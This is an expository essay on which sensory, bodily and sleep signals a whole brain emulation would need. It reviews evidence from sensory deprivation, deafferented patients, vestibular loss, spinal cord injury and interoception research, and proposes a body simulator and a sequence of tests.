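People who lose much of their sight, often in old age, sometimes begin to see patterns, faces or small figures in elaborate costume. This is called Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with it are usually mentally healthy and know, or soon work out, that what they see is not real. The visions can go on for years.

Losing sight alone seems to be enough to cause hallucinations. *Visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding in sighted subjects* (Merabet and colleagues, 2004) reports that ten of 13 healthy people blindfolded for five days had visual hallucinations, from spots of light to faces and landscapes. They could still hear, touch and talk, so neither isolation nor a general lack of stimulation can explain the hallucinations.

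The usual explanation is that neurons keep their average activity within a certain range. When signals from the eyes stop or weaken, cells in the visual cortex become more excitable, until small random fluctuations can make them fire. A lifetime of seeing has shaped the connections between these cells, so the resulting activity tends to produce images of things the person could have seen. Zubek found that volunteers became more sensitive to touch, pain, sound and smell after a week in darkness, which fits the idea that the brain compensates for lost input by becoming more excitable.

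Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) built this explanation into a computer model in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*. They trained an artificial neural network on simple images, gave its units a rule for keeping their activity steady, and then removed the input. After a while, the network's activity settled into patterns that matched the images it had learned. The network was tiny compared with a visual cortex, but it shows that software can hallucinate without damage or a programming error. A faithful brain emulation that receives no visual input should also hallucinate if it includes the slow adjustments in excitability.

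If an emulated person reports seeing faces in the dark during testing, engineers may suspect a bad scan when the cause is missing sensory input. Restoring the input would be the first thing to try.

### Cortex with no connections at all

Children with severe epilepsy in one half of the brain sometimes undergo hemispherotomy, an operation in which surgeons disconnect the diseased half but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex stays alive, but it receives no sensory input, controls no muscles and has no contact with the rest of the brain.

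*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of ten such children before and after surgery. While the children were awake, the connected half of the brain showed activity typical of wakefulness. The isolated half produced large, slow waves, fewer than two per second, much like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia. These waves persisted for months and years.

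The isolated cortex probably has nothing like ordinary waking experience, although a scalp recording can't prove that. It was also diseased before the operation, which may have affected its later activity.

A whole brain emulation started with no input would not necessarily sleep. The surgery that isolates the cortex from the senses also cuts it off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep it awake. Experiments on cats in the 1930s and 1940s separated the effects of losing sensation from those of losing this arousal system. When Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain, the cortex in front of the cut stayed in a sleep-like state, which he blamed on the loss of sensation. Later experimenters found that the cats' brains still woke up after damage to the sensory pathways alone, but stayed asleep after damage to the brainstem's arousal system alone.

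A whole brain emulation would include the brainstem, so if it were started without a body it might well be awake, but unable to see, feel limbs or a heartbeat, or call for help. An emulation of the cortex alone, or one that left out the brainstem's chemical signals, would more likely fall into slow-wave activity. Sandberg and Bostrom call modelling those signals "probably crucial". Operators who want to pause an emulation should therefore stop the program rather than cut off its inputs while it runs, which could leave a person conscious in conditions worse than any volunteer has faced.

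### Losing output but keeping input

In locked-in syndrome, the brain loses most of its output but keeps most of its input. The usual cause is a brainstem stroke that destroys the pathways carrying commands to the muscles. The person can still see, hear and think, and often feel, but can move only the eyes or eyelids. Most patients communicate by blinking or looking up as someone reads out letters.

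Many people with chronic locked-in syndrome say they are happy, though healthy people tend to assume that such a life must be unbearable. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked patients to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before the illness. Forty-seven rated themselves happy and 18 unhappy. People who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier, and 7% said they wanted euthanasia.

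The survey went to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, but 26 of them skipped the questions about quality of life. Of the remaining 65, 47 said they were happy. The true share among the 168 members could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. The missing people probably include many of the most depressed and the least able to communicate, and the survey couldn't reach those who had already died. Rousseau and colleagues (2015) followed members of the same association for six years and found fairly stable ratings, but a follow-up has the same limitation.

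Even the pessimistic figure means that dozens of people have lost almost every voluntary movement and still call themselves happy. They still had full sight and hearing, the inner signals of a living body, and a slow but reliable way to make other people respond. The unhappy respondents were more often anxious and dissatisfied with how little they could get out or enjoy leisure activities. An environment simulator could help with those problems.

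### The floor

On this evidence, an awake emulation should not go more than an hour or so without patterned, changing input, and even that limit assumes that it still receives breathing, heartbeat and other signals from inside the body. The emulated person also needs at least one dependable way to act and get a response. Without this minimum, a healthy brain can be expected to deteriorate. The time limit is a cautious guess based on flotation, and meeting the minimum for years would not guarantee a normal mind.

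| What was removed | For how long | What followed | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but students expected symptoms | 4 hours | Restlessness, odd perceptions, lower scores on some tests | Moderate: clear overall difference, but only 20 students |
| Most outside sensation, in a flotation tank | About 1 hour | Relaxation, less anxiety | High that it is safe for most people; lower that flotation itself causes the benefit |
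| Light and sound | 1 to 7 days | Shorter stories, slower alpha rhythm, craving for stimulation; few losses on standard tests | Moderate: several laboratories agree |
| Pattern in light and sound | 2 to 14 days | Poorer reasoning and fluency, slower alpha rhythm, loss of drive afterwards | Moderate for these; low for the warped surroundings reported at McGill |
| Sight alone | 5 days to many years | Hallucinations in many people, who usually know they are not real | High that it happens; moderate on the mechanism |
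| All connections to an area of cortex | Months to years | Slow waves like those of deep sleep | Moderate: ten children, all with prior brain disease |
| Nearly all voluntary movement | Years | Most respondents call themselves happy | Low for the exact share; high that a good life is possible for some |

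## Supplying touch, position sense and balance

A handful of people have working muscles but can't feel where their limbs are or what they are touching, the reverse of locked-in syndrome, in which people can often feel their bodies but hardly move them. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of a simulated body that moves correctly but returns too little information about what it is doing.

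### What the sensors respond to

Muscle spindles are small capsules that lie among the fibres of a muscle. When the muscle lengthens, it stretches the spindles, and the nerve endings wrapped around them fire faster. A rough model of the firing rate is r = r₀ + aL + b(dL/dt), where L is the muscle's length, dL/dt is how fast it is lengthening, r₀ is a baseline rate, and a and b set the sensitivity.

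Each spindle also contains tiny muscle fibres. The spinal cord tightens and loosens these to keep the spindle sensitive while the main muscle shortens, which changes r₀, a and b from moment to moment. A body simulator therefore needs the cord's commands to the spindles as well as the angle of every joint. Without those commands, an arm held still would produce the same signal whether the person was relaxed or braced for a blow.

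Tendon organs sit where muscle meets tendon and respond to force. Biomechanical programs often simplify a muscle to a line with a length and a tension, roughly what spindles and tendon organs measure. Sandberg and Bostrom describe simulated lampreys, stick insects and cat hind legs that already used feedback from stretch receptors to adapt their movements. For human bodies, Zanichelli and colleagues point to OpenSim, which models muscles and bones in detail, and MuJoCo, a fast physics engine that handles contact well.

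Touch takes more work to simulate. The palm side of one hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors of four main types. Two types keep firing while something presses on or stretches the skin, and two respond mainly to changes, such as a glass starting to slip or vibration from a rough surface. The simulator has to calculate where objects meet the skin, how the skin deforms and which receptors lie underneath.

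Sandberg and Bostrom say realistic touch may need a thousand or more updates per second. The fastest receptors respond to vibrations of several hundred cycles per second, and a simulator must sample a vibration at least twice per cycle to reproduce it. But part of the usual argument for such speed is based on force-feedback devices, whose motors can start to shake against a living hand if updates arrive too slowly. An emulated hand has no motor pushing against it, so slower updates might be enough for everything except fine vibration.

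The inner ear has two kinds of balance sensor. The three semicircular canals detect turning. When the head turns, the fluid in a canal lags behind and bends a flap of sensory cells. The resulting signal follows the speed of the turn during ordinary movements and fades over several seconds if the turn continues at a steady speed. A simulator can imitate a canal by taking the head's rotation speed around that canal's axis and filtering out the constant part.

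The otolith organs detect gravity and straight-line acceleration together, because both shift the small crystals that rest on their sensory cells. They respond to f = g − a, where g is gravity and a is the head's acceleration. Tipping the head back and speeding up in a car can therefore produce much the same signal, and the brain uses vision and the semicircular canals to tell them apart. If a designer supplied separate readings for tilt and acceleration, the brain would receive input that no living ear produces.

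Simulating balance takes only a few equations per ear, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom call its computational demands "minuscule". But the signals also have to arrive on time. A reflex turns the eyes opposite to each head movement within about a hundredth of a second, and if it fails or runs late, the world seems to bounce with every step.

### Living without touch and position sense

Ian Waterman (IW in research papers) was 19 when an illness that followed a viral infection destroyed the large nerve fibres that carry touch and position sense from below his neck. A woman called GL lost the same fibres at 31, from the lower face down. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018) studied both patients and a third, WL, who also fell ill at 31, in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*. All three kept their motor nerves, their inner ears and the thin fibres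 that carry temperature and pain. According to *The importance of visual control and biomechanics*, later tests showed that Waterman's sense of pain and deep touch is also impaired.

At first Waterman could not make any controlled movement, although nothing was wrong with his muscles. He taught himself to move by watching his limbs and planning each action, which took several years, according to *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*. He then walked unaided for many years, but by his sixties he used a wheelchair for anything beyond a few metres. GL never walked unaided again. She gave up trying because it was so demanding, and a wheelchair let her lead a nearly normal family life. WL regained her muscle strength within about a month, but more than a decade later she still could not walk and was less steady than the other two.

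Vision can replace much of the missing information. Miall and colleagues asked the three patients to reach for a target while holding a robot arm that pushed the hand sideways. The patients could not see their hands, but a cursor on a screen showed the hand's position, and all three learned to correct for the push. They could judge the direction of a push as well as healthy people when they could see the cursor, but needed stronger pushes when they could not. Healthy volunteers could judge the direction from the movement of their heads alone about as well as the patients could without the cursor, so the patients may have been relying on their inner ears when the cursor was hidden.

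A patient can succeed at laboratory tasks and still have serious trouble in everyday life. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes an earlier patient, GO, who could tap his fingers, trace shapes and press with a chosen force while he watched his hands. He could no longer do these things after about 30 seconds without sight or touch. In daily life, his hands were nearly useless. Waterman, GL and WL also have trouble with ordinary manual tasks. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, they reached more slowly than healthy people when picking up objects and opened their hands wider. They often held unused fingers out straight or folded them into the palm, perhaps to keep the object in view or to have less to control.

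Waterman's compensation also takes up his attention all day. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he has to think about every action, including sitting, and even a head cold can send him to bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move. An emulated scientist in the same condition might look graceful and pass a reasoning test while seated, yet have little attention left for research during an ordinary day. An environment simulator could reduce this burden by holding the body upright in its chair.

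His gestures survived better than his practical movements. In early experiments, his gestures kept time with his speech even when he could not see his hands, although he could not handle objects reliably under the same conditions. The researchers concluded that gesture relies on a system tied to language and needs no feedback from the body. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* challenges this conclusion. Its closer analysis found that when he could not see his hands, the timing of his gestures became slightly less regular and the gestures became more forceful. Forceful gestures move the head, where he still has feeling, so he had probably found another source of feedback.

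The effect on the sense of self is harder to measure. Waterman has said that at first he felt as if he were floating, with no contact with the bed beneath him. *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives* reports that the loss also affects whether he and GL interpret sensations from their own point of view or from one outside themselves. In *Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*, the two listened to descriptions of places and answered questions about them. Both were slower than healthy people, but Waterman made fewer errors and GL made more. Neither appears to have lost their memories or identity. Evidence about their moods comes mainly from life stories, which can show that someone built a good life but not how often they were miserable.

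These people are also a poor sample. Doctors know of very few cases worldwide. Miall and colleagues also point out that Waterman and GL have taken part in movement studies for over two decades and probably perform far better than someone who has just lost these senses. WL, who had never been in such a study, may be a better guide to what an unprepared emulation would face.

### Living without a working inner ear

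Loss of balance function on both sides (bilateral vestibulopathy) makes people unsteady, especially in the dark, and may also affect memory. In 2005 Thomas Brandt's group studied ten patients whose balance nerves surgeons had cut on both sides five to ten years earlier to treat neurofibromatosis type 2, which causes tumours on those nerves. The patients tried to find a platform in a virtual pool. *From ear to uncertainty* reports that they did well when they could see the platform and badly when they had to remember where it was. They only moved a cursor with a mouse, so unsteadiness can't explain the result. Their memory for other things was normal or better, but their hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, was 16.9% smaller than in matched healthy people.

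Other groups looking for this shrinkage have had mixed results. Schöne, Rebsamen and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal volume in patients with bilateral and unilateral peripheral vestibular dysfunction*, scanned 55 patients, 19 with loss on both sides, and 39 healthy people. The left hippocampus averaged 4.00 millilitres in the bilateral group and 3.95 in the healthy group, a difference well within chance. Seven of the 19 had only partial loss, though, so the study doesn't rule out shrinkage after complete loss.

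Smith (2023), in *Interpreting the meaning of changes in hippocampal volume associated with vestibular loss*, found 16 studies of various balance disorders. One study of 12 patients with bilateral loss found no change. *Beyond Dizziness* found a smaller middle part of the hippocampus in 15 patients who still had some vestibular function, and *Functional and anatomical alterations in bilateral vestibulopathy* found shrinkage next to the hippocampus in 13. Reviewers also disagree on how to classify the results. Smith lists a study of 27 patients as showing a loss in one subregion, while Schöne and colleagues appear to list the same study as showing no change. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic research on the vestibular-hippocampal pathway in neurodegenerative diseases*, still presents the 16.9% figure as confirmed by imaging, but that figure comes from the original ten patients, whose tumour disease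 may have contributed.

The problems with spatial tasks are better established than the shrinkage. Dordevic, Sulzer and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic, Mild Vestibulopathy Leads to Deficits in Spatial Tasks*, found that people with mild, long-standing loss did worse on spatial tasks that rely on the inner ear, while their other mental abilities and brain volumes were intact. Smith argues that the missing signals cause the trouble directly, not through shrinkage. When experimenters disabled rats' inner ears with a drug, place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, began to lose their normal patterns within an hour. They recovered over the next few days as the drug wore off. The drug may have affected the rats' hearing too, but the change was too fast for shrinkage to explain. If Smith is right, an emulation without balance signals could become worse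 at keeping track of places almost immediately, and restoring the signals could fix it.

Kuldavletova, Navarro Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral vestibulopathy affects spatial and temporal perception*, tested how well 30 patients and 35 healthy people could judge their own movements with their eyes shut. When they walked towards a ball they had seen, the patients stopped 13% short on average and the healthy people 5% short. The patients turned about 19 degrees too far when asked to turn 90 degrees. They had more trouble when the experimenters led them along two sides of a triangle and then asked them to walk straight back to the start, a task that combines distance and direction. But the patients were about 20 years older on average, which may account for some of the difference.

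The evidence on attention is mixed. In the same study, participants reproduced a time interval while reading numbers aloud. The patients judged the intervals accurately and the healthy people did not, although the researchers had expected the patients to do worse because balance problems would use up their attention. The 2026 review reports marked attention problems in people with advanced Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that also damages hearing. Hearing loss can impair thinking on its own, so Dobbels, Mertens and colleagues (2020) examined hearing alongside spatial memory in *The Virtual Morris Water Task in 64 Patients With Bilateral Vestibulopathy*. Smith concludes from the recent literature that hearing loss and vestibular loss both contribute.

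Anxiety is common in people with balance disorders. The 15 patients in *Beyond Dizziness* reported more anxiety about finding their way than healthy people did. It is hard to tell how much of the anxiety comes from the missing signals and how much from a reasonable fear of falling or getting lost. An emulated person who could not fall might be spared some of it, but disturbed balance can also make people feel detached from themselves.

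### Silent limbs and phantom limbs

An emulated person would still feel a leg that the body simulator left out. Most people who lose a limb continue to feel it, and many feel pain in it. Some people with a complete spinal cord injury also feel phantom legs, occasionally in a different position from their real ones. Years after an amputation, brain scans still show an orderly map of the missing hand when the person tries to move its fingers. An emulation made from the brain of someone with two legs would contain the maps for both legs.

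When doctors numb all the nerves to a healthy volunteer's arm, the volunteer often begins to feel a phantom arm within an hour, sometimes swollen or in the wrong position. If an emulation received no signals from a limb, that limb could likewise start to feel strange soon, without months of adaptation.

Whether a phantom limb would hurt depends on the cause of phantom pain, which researchers still dispute. One explanation is changes in the brain, which an emulation could reproduce. Another is stray signals from the cut nerves and the cells that feed them. An emulation built without a leg would have no injured nerve to produce such signals, but random noise on the unused input channel might have the same effect. Damage within the spinal cord can also cause pain, so a poorly connected model of the cord is another possible source.

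If an emulated person reports a painful or frozen arm, engineers should first check the arm's signals and whether they match what the person sees. Some amputees get relief from watching a reflection of their intact hand where the missing one would be, though trials have had mixed results. An emulation could see and feel a complete simulated arm, which should work better than a mirror, but nobody can test that yet.

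### The missing spinal cord

The spinal cord is a more immediate problem, because a generic one could leave a new emulation paralysed for subjective months. Sandberg and Bostrom base that estimate on rehabilitation times, and raise a similar concern about the retina and the clusters of nerve cells that help control the organs.

The delay would be worse for the person than for the project's budget. Someone who woke up paralysed, not knowing whether it would end, might panic or despair even if the brain emulation were accurate. The best solution is to scan the person's own spinal cord, which would add little to the cost. This has to be planned from the beginning, because the cord can be scanned only if it has been preserved.

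An emulated person without a spinal cord could use a decoder, software that learns to interpret activity in the motor cortex, to answer questions and move a simple hand on the first day while learning to control the rest of the body. Brain implants that use such software have let paralysed people steer a computer cursor after a short calibration. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly note that the interface can adapt as well as the emulated brain. The decoder would not replace the cord's reflexes or its control of the muscle spindles, so fluent walking could still take months.

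### What to supply first

The patients' histories show what people can survive without, but an emulation should wake with more than that minimum. Waterman's recovery took years of effort, and he still has to concentrate to move. Where a signal takes little computation to supply, there is little reason to make anyone go through that.

| Signal | When the emulation starts | Could a person relearn without it? |
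|---|---|---|
| Balance | Supply in full, without delay | Partly; finding one's way in the dark stays harder |
| Limb position and movement | Supply for the whole body | Sometimes, over years and with constant attention |
| Muscle force | Supply a simple version | Unclear, because the patients lost it together with position sense |
| Contact and pressure | Supply finely on the hands and face, coarsely elsewhere | Partly; handling objects stays slow and awkward |
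| Fine texture and vibration | Can wait | Probably, though these patients lost far more than this |
| Warmth and pain | Supply warmth and a mild warning signal | Unknown, because the patients largely kept both |

The safest approach is to start with a full set of signals and remove some later. If an emulation wakes with a half-silent body and feels terrible, nobody will know whether the scan or the body is at fault. A sensible order of tests would be:

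1. Test the sensors without a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording activity along living people's nerves and spinal cords, which engineers could compare with the simulator's output for the same movements.
2. Connect the cord to the body and check simple reflexes, such as the knee jerk.
3. Wake the person lying down, with every signal on, and ask them to read a sign while turning their head. If the letters blur or bounce, the balance signals are probably late or wrong.
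4. Ask them to hold a cup and touch their nose, first with their eyes open and then with their eyes closed for at least a minute, since GO's control lasted about 30 seconds.
5. Move on to sitting, standing and walking, then repeat each during a demanding conversation. Someone who is compensating as Waterman does will slow down, stumble or lose the thread.
6. With the person's consent, remove one signal at a time, starting with fine texture, and restore it if they struggle.

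An emulation should never lack both position sense and balance. Waterman and GL still have working inner ears, and people with bilateral vestibulopathy rely heavily on signals from their muscles and joints, so neither group shows how someone would manage without both senses.

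## Supplying heartbeat, breathing, hormones and sleep

Ian Waterman and GL lost touch and position sense but kept most of the signals from inside their bodies, which reach the brain through thinner nerve fibres and the blood. An emulation of the brain alone would receive nothing by either route, so its body simulator would have to supply the signals for heartbeat, breathing and hunger, unless its designer decided that the person could do without them.

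### How the brain learns about the body

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut, and about four-fifths of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. Together with a neighbouring nerve, it carries signals about how full the lungs and stomach are and how hard each heartbeat stretches the main arteries. Other thin fibres from the organs, muscles and skin enter the spinal cord and carry signals for pain, temperature and some sensations from the heart and gut. Signals from both routes reach the insula, a fold of cortex that is active when people attend to their bodies.

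The blood carries hormones, glucose, oxygen, carbon dioxide and molecules released by the immune system. A barrier keeps many substances out of the brain, but a few small regions have leaky vessels and can detect substances in the blood directly. Some cells in the hypothalamus respond to the blood's temperature, and cells in the brainstem respond to the acidity that carbon dioxide causes. Cortisol crosses the barrier and acts on neurons in many areas. Blood chemistry can change feelings quickly. The review *Understanding Emotions* notes that an injection of cholecystokinin, a hormone the gut also makes, can cause a panic attack.

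Nerve signals can enter an emulation through its input channels, but signals carried in the blood, such as hormones, have an effect only if the brain model includes the receptors and chemistry they act on. The computing estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons respond. A brain model built to those estimates would hardly respond to hormones, even if they were simulated perfectly.

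To leave a signal out safely, a designer also has to hold it at a healthy value rather than set it to zero. When the pressure sensors in the arteries stop firing, the brainstem reacts as if blood pressure had collapsed, speeding up the heart and tightening the blood vessels. A complete lack of thyroid hormone causes serious illness.

### When the expected heartbeat never arrives

The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett think the brain constantly predicts the state of the body and corrects its predictions when signals from the body don't match them. On their accounts, an emotion depends on how the brain explains those signals in the situation. A pounding heart might contribute to fear in a dark street and to excitement at a concert.

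A simple version of the correction is e = p + w(s − p), where p is the predicted heart rate, s is the rate the nerves signal and e is the brain's estimate. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the brain treats the signal as more reliable.

Suppose an emulated woman hears glass break at night. Her brain predicts a heart rate of 110 beats per minute, but a crude body simulator keeps it at 65. If her brain weights the two equally (w = 0.5), it estimates 87.5, so her body seems calmer than the situation calls for. Her brain sends stronger commands to the heart, but her heart rate stays at 65.

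If the mismatch continues for weeks, her brain could adapt by giving the signal from her heart less weight. With w at 0.1, the estimate is 105.5, close to what she expected, and fear might feel almost normal. Her brain could instead learn that this heart never speeds up and lower its prediction to 65, and fear might then start to feel flat.

The effect of a missing heartbeat signal is harder to predict. Her brain might treat the signal's absence as a fault and ignore it, or as evidence that her heart has stopped. Seth has also suggested that failures to predict the body's internal signals could make people feel unreal. The theory therefore allows for panic, numbness or hardly any change, and we can't tell which to expect until someone measures how much weight the brain gives these signals.

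Some patients come close to this situation. Many people with heart failure live at home for years with an implanted pump that pushes blood in a steady stream, often leaving no pulse a nurse can feel at the wrist. A brain can evidently tolerate a very weak pulse, but these people's own hearts usually still beat, and their breathing and blood chemistry still change with effort.

### Emotion after the body is cut off

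In 1884 William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in the body. Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s, partly because cats still behaved emotionally after surgeons had removed their sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action. Cats can't report what they feel, so later researchers studied people with spinal cord injuries. A complete injury blocks the signals that travel up the spinal cord from the body below it. If James was right, people with higher injuries should have duller emotions.

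For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, asked 25 men with spinal cord injuries to compare their feelings before and after injury. They had been injured between two and 17 years earlier. All five men with neck injuries said they felt less fear, four of them much less. All five with upper-chest injuries also reported less fear, three of them much less. Three men with injuries near the bottom of the cord said they felt more fear. One man with a neck injury had dropped a burning cigarette in bed, out of reach, and noticed that he wasn't afraid. Another still described himself as afraid before a hard exam, but without the shaking or the hollow feeling in his stomach.

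Anger and sexual excitement also declined on average, but 23 of the 25 men choked up or wept more easily than before. Tears and a lump in the throat occur above the injury, so the men could still feel them. This explains why sentimental feelings survived but not why they grew stronger.

Hohmann began the study expecting to find a loss of feeling. He also judged the size of each change himself, partly by how colourfully the man described it. Some of the men had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed, and explained the contradiction by saying that Hohmann was "one of us". That may have made them more honest with him, or more inclined to tell him what he seemed to expect.

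In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) tried to avoid these problems. They told their interviewers that both theories were equally valid, and asked 37 patients to recall similar frightening events from before and after their injuries. For each event, the patients ticked statements about bodily reactions, such as shaky hands, and about thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort.

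Twenty-three patients could recall comparable frights from before and after their injury. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, an increase of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. The average bodily score stayed at 7.6, although patients with higher injuries tended to report fewer bodily reactions. Measured the same way, the increase in mental anger was less than half as large and well within chance.

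All 37 patients also rated how five emotions had changed in strength, speed, duration and frequency. The average ratings pointed towards stronger emotion on 18 of the 20 scales, and on 16 of the 20 even among the 14 patients with neck injuries.

This is better evidence than the 1966 interviews, because Bermond and colleagues scored the two events separately. But people may remember a recent fright more vividly than one from before the accident, which would make fear seem to have grown. The 20 scales also came from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

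Later studies have not settled the matter. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a 2015 experiment by Pistoia's group in which people with complete spinal cord injuries recognized emotional faces normally but had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and anger-provoking scenes. It also cites a 1994 study by Montoya and Schandry, in which injured people were worse at perceiving their heartbeats and reported weaker emotions than healthy people.

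Depression, anxiety and nerve pain are common after spinal injury and could change emotions by themselves. Some patients also have sudden surges in blood pressure that bring on anxiety. Lucci and colleagues suggest comparing injured people with patients who have had another life-changing loss, such as the removal of a breast or prostate.

Even a flawless study of spinal injury would be a weak test of whether feeling needs the body, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and blood still carries signals from the body to the brain. Three of Hohmann's five men with neck injuries must have had incomplete injuries, because complete ones at the same level would have stopped their breathing.

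### A body that doesn't react

Pure autonomic failure is closer to having a crude body simulator. In this rare disease, which usually begins in middle age or later, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. The brain can still receive signals from the body, but those signals change little under stress because the body hardly reacts.

Lecture notes from Le Moyne College list the disease as evidence that feelings need bodily arousal, but the evidence is mixed. Hugo Critchley and his colleagues in London found signs of slightly blunted emotion in these patients. The same group later found no clear impairment in their social understanding or decision-making. The studies were small, and the patients may feel different for other reasons, such as fainting when they stand up.

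A false heart signal can bias a person's judgement even when their real body is behaving normally. In 1966 Stuart Valins showed young men pictures of partly undressed women while playing sounds that he said were their own heartbeats. The sounds changed speed for some pictures and stayed steady for others, whatever the men's hearts were doing. The men rated pictures as more attractive when the sounds changed speed, but this preference was much weaker among men who knew the sounds were meaningless. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when people had little time to look at each picture. The false heartbeat may therefore have prompted the men to look for something attractive in the picture, rather than directly changing what they felt.

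The body may matter more for sustaining an emotion than for starting it. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* reports that in mice, a brain rhythm driven by breathing helped sustain freezing in fear but did not trigger it. But according to the same paper, there is little evidence that suppressing bodily feedback changes emotion.

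An emulated person whose heart never speeds up would therefore probably still recognize danger and want to escape it, but the fear might feel weaker or fade sooner. Anders Sandberg similarly told Gizmodo that leaving out the fluttering of a nervous stomach would change how fear feels to an emulation. Simulating a heart that reacts takes very little computation, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

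### Testing whether someone can feel their heart

Engineers would want to check that an emulated person receives the simulated signals, but the heartbeat-counting task, the obvious test, is a poor one. People silently count their heartbeats for perhaps half a minute without taking their pulse. Their score is 1 − |R − C|/R, where R is the recorded number of beats and C is the number counted.

Someone who doesn't feel their heartbeat can still score well on a test of counting it. If a man's heart beats 64 times in a minute and he counts the seconds instead, he reports 60 and scores 0.94. Scores fall sharply when experimenters tell people to count only the beats they feel. In one experiment, patients' counts barely changed when doctors altered the speed of their pacemakers.

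Newer tasks make guessing less useful. In one, people hear tones at different delays after each heartbeat and judge which tones coincide with it. In another, they say whether a series of tones is faster or slower than their heart, and the experimenter varies the tones to separate a general bias from sensitivity. Researchers can also record the brain's electrical response to each beat, which requires no answer, although the recording can pick up the heart's own electrical activity.

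An emulation would allow a cleaner version of the pacemaker test. With the person's consent, engineers could speed up the simulated heart by 20 beats per minute at random moments and ask the person when it changed. They could also look for the brain's response to each beat without interference from a real heart. Many healthy people are bad at these tasks, so engineers should compare the results with the person's own scores from before the scan.

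### What a minimal body would contain

Sandberg and Bostrom think simple models of body chemistry might be enough. They put the number of chemical compounds in the body at roughly 2,000 to 2,500, most of which change over seconds or more slowly. Updating 2,500 compounds ten times a second, with 100 calculations per compound each time, would take 2.5 million calculations a second, far fewer than a phone can do. The simulation would need much more computation if it had to model how proteins interact, since one estimate gives about 650,000 interactions.

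A simulated heart can start with one equation, dH/dt = (T − H)/τ, where H is the current heart rate, T is the target rate and τ sets how quickly H approaches T. If the resting rate is 65 beats per minute, running upstairs adds 40 and a fright adds 20, then T is 125. With a τ of ten seconds, the heart rate rises from 65 to about 103 in ten seconds. A better model would use a shorter τ for the vagus nerve, which can slow the heart within a beat or two, and a longer one for adrenaline.

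The part of T that depends on fear has to come from the brain emulator's nerve commands. If the environment simulator instead sped up the heart whenever something frightening appeared, a person who wasn't frightened would feel her heart race for no reason.

Breathing needs a similar loop. Effort produces carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide drives the urge to breathe, and breathing removes it. An error in this loop could be terrifying. When researchers paralysed volunteers and kept them on a ventilator with enough oxygen, the volunteers still felt an intense hunger for air if their carbon dioxide rose. The simulator should therefore limit how high carbon dioxide can rise.

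| Part | What to simulate | What to simplify or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and blood pressure | A pulse that responds to effort, posture and fear | Heart valves and individual small vessels |
| Breathing | Lung stretch, airflow in the nose, and carbon dioxide that rises with effort | Gas exchange in each part of the lung |
| Temperature | A stable core with a small daily rise and fall, and skin that responds to the surroundings | Heat flow through each tissue |
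| Hunger and thirst | Glucose and appetite hormones that change with meals, and a stomach that feels full | Most of digestion |
| Slower hormones | The person's own usual levels and rhythms | The inner workings of the glands |
| Bladder and bowels | A steady "empty" signal | Nearly everything else |
| Immune signals | A constant healthy level | Infection and inflammation |

This list is a starting point, because the models Sandberg and Bostrom cite were built to predict measurements in patients, and nobody has tested whether a brain connected to one would feel normal. Sandberg told Gizmodo that hormones are easy to simulate compared with the brain, and that the hard part is finding out what controls their production. He would leave out the spleen and most of the mechanics of the intestine. He was less sure about gut microbes, which may affect mood, but said people can experiment with their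 own microbes before anyone is uploaded.

An emulated person can't starve, so a designer could switch hunger off. But meals structure the day and bring people together, and someone who never gets hungry may stop enjoying food. It would be safer to start with ordinary hunger and let the person turn it down later.

### Sleep and the length of a day

Most of the machinery for sleep is in the brain, so an accurate emulation should get sleepy whether or not anyone plans for it. Sleep researchers describe two processes that regulate sleep. A clock in the hypothalamus runs on a cycle of roughly 24 hours, and light resets it each day. Sleep pressure builds up during waking and falls during sleep.

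In a standard model, sleep pressure during waking is S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2), where S₀ is the pressure on waking and t is hours awake. During sleep, it is S(t) = S₀e^(−t/4.2), where S₀ is now the pressure at bedtime and t is hours asleep. If someone wakes with a pressure of 0.15, it reaches about 0.65 after 16 hours awake, and eight hours of sleep bring it down to about 0.10. The time constants come from brain-wave recordings and differ between people.

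Sleepiness depends partly on adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain while people are awake. Caffeine works by blocking its receptors. The circadian clock depends on genes that switch on and off inside cells. A brain model that represents only electrical activity could omit both and produce a person who never feels sleepy.

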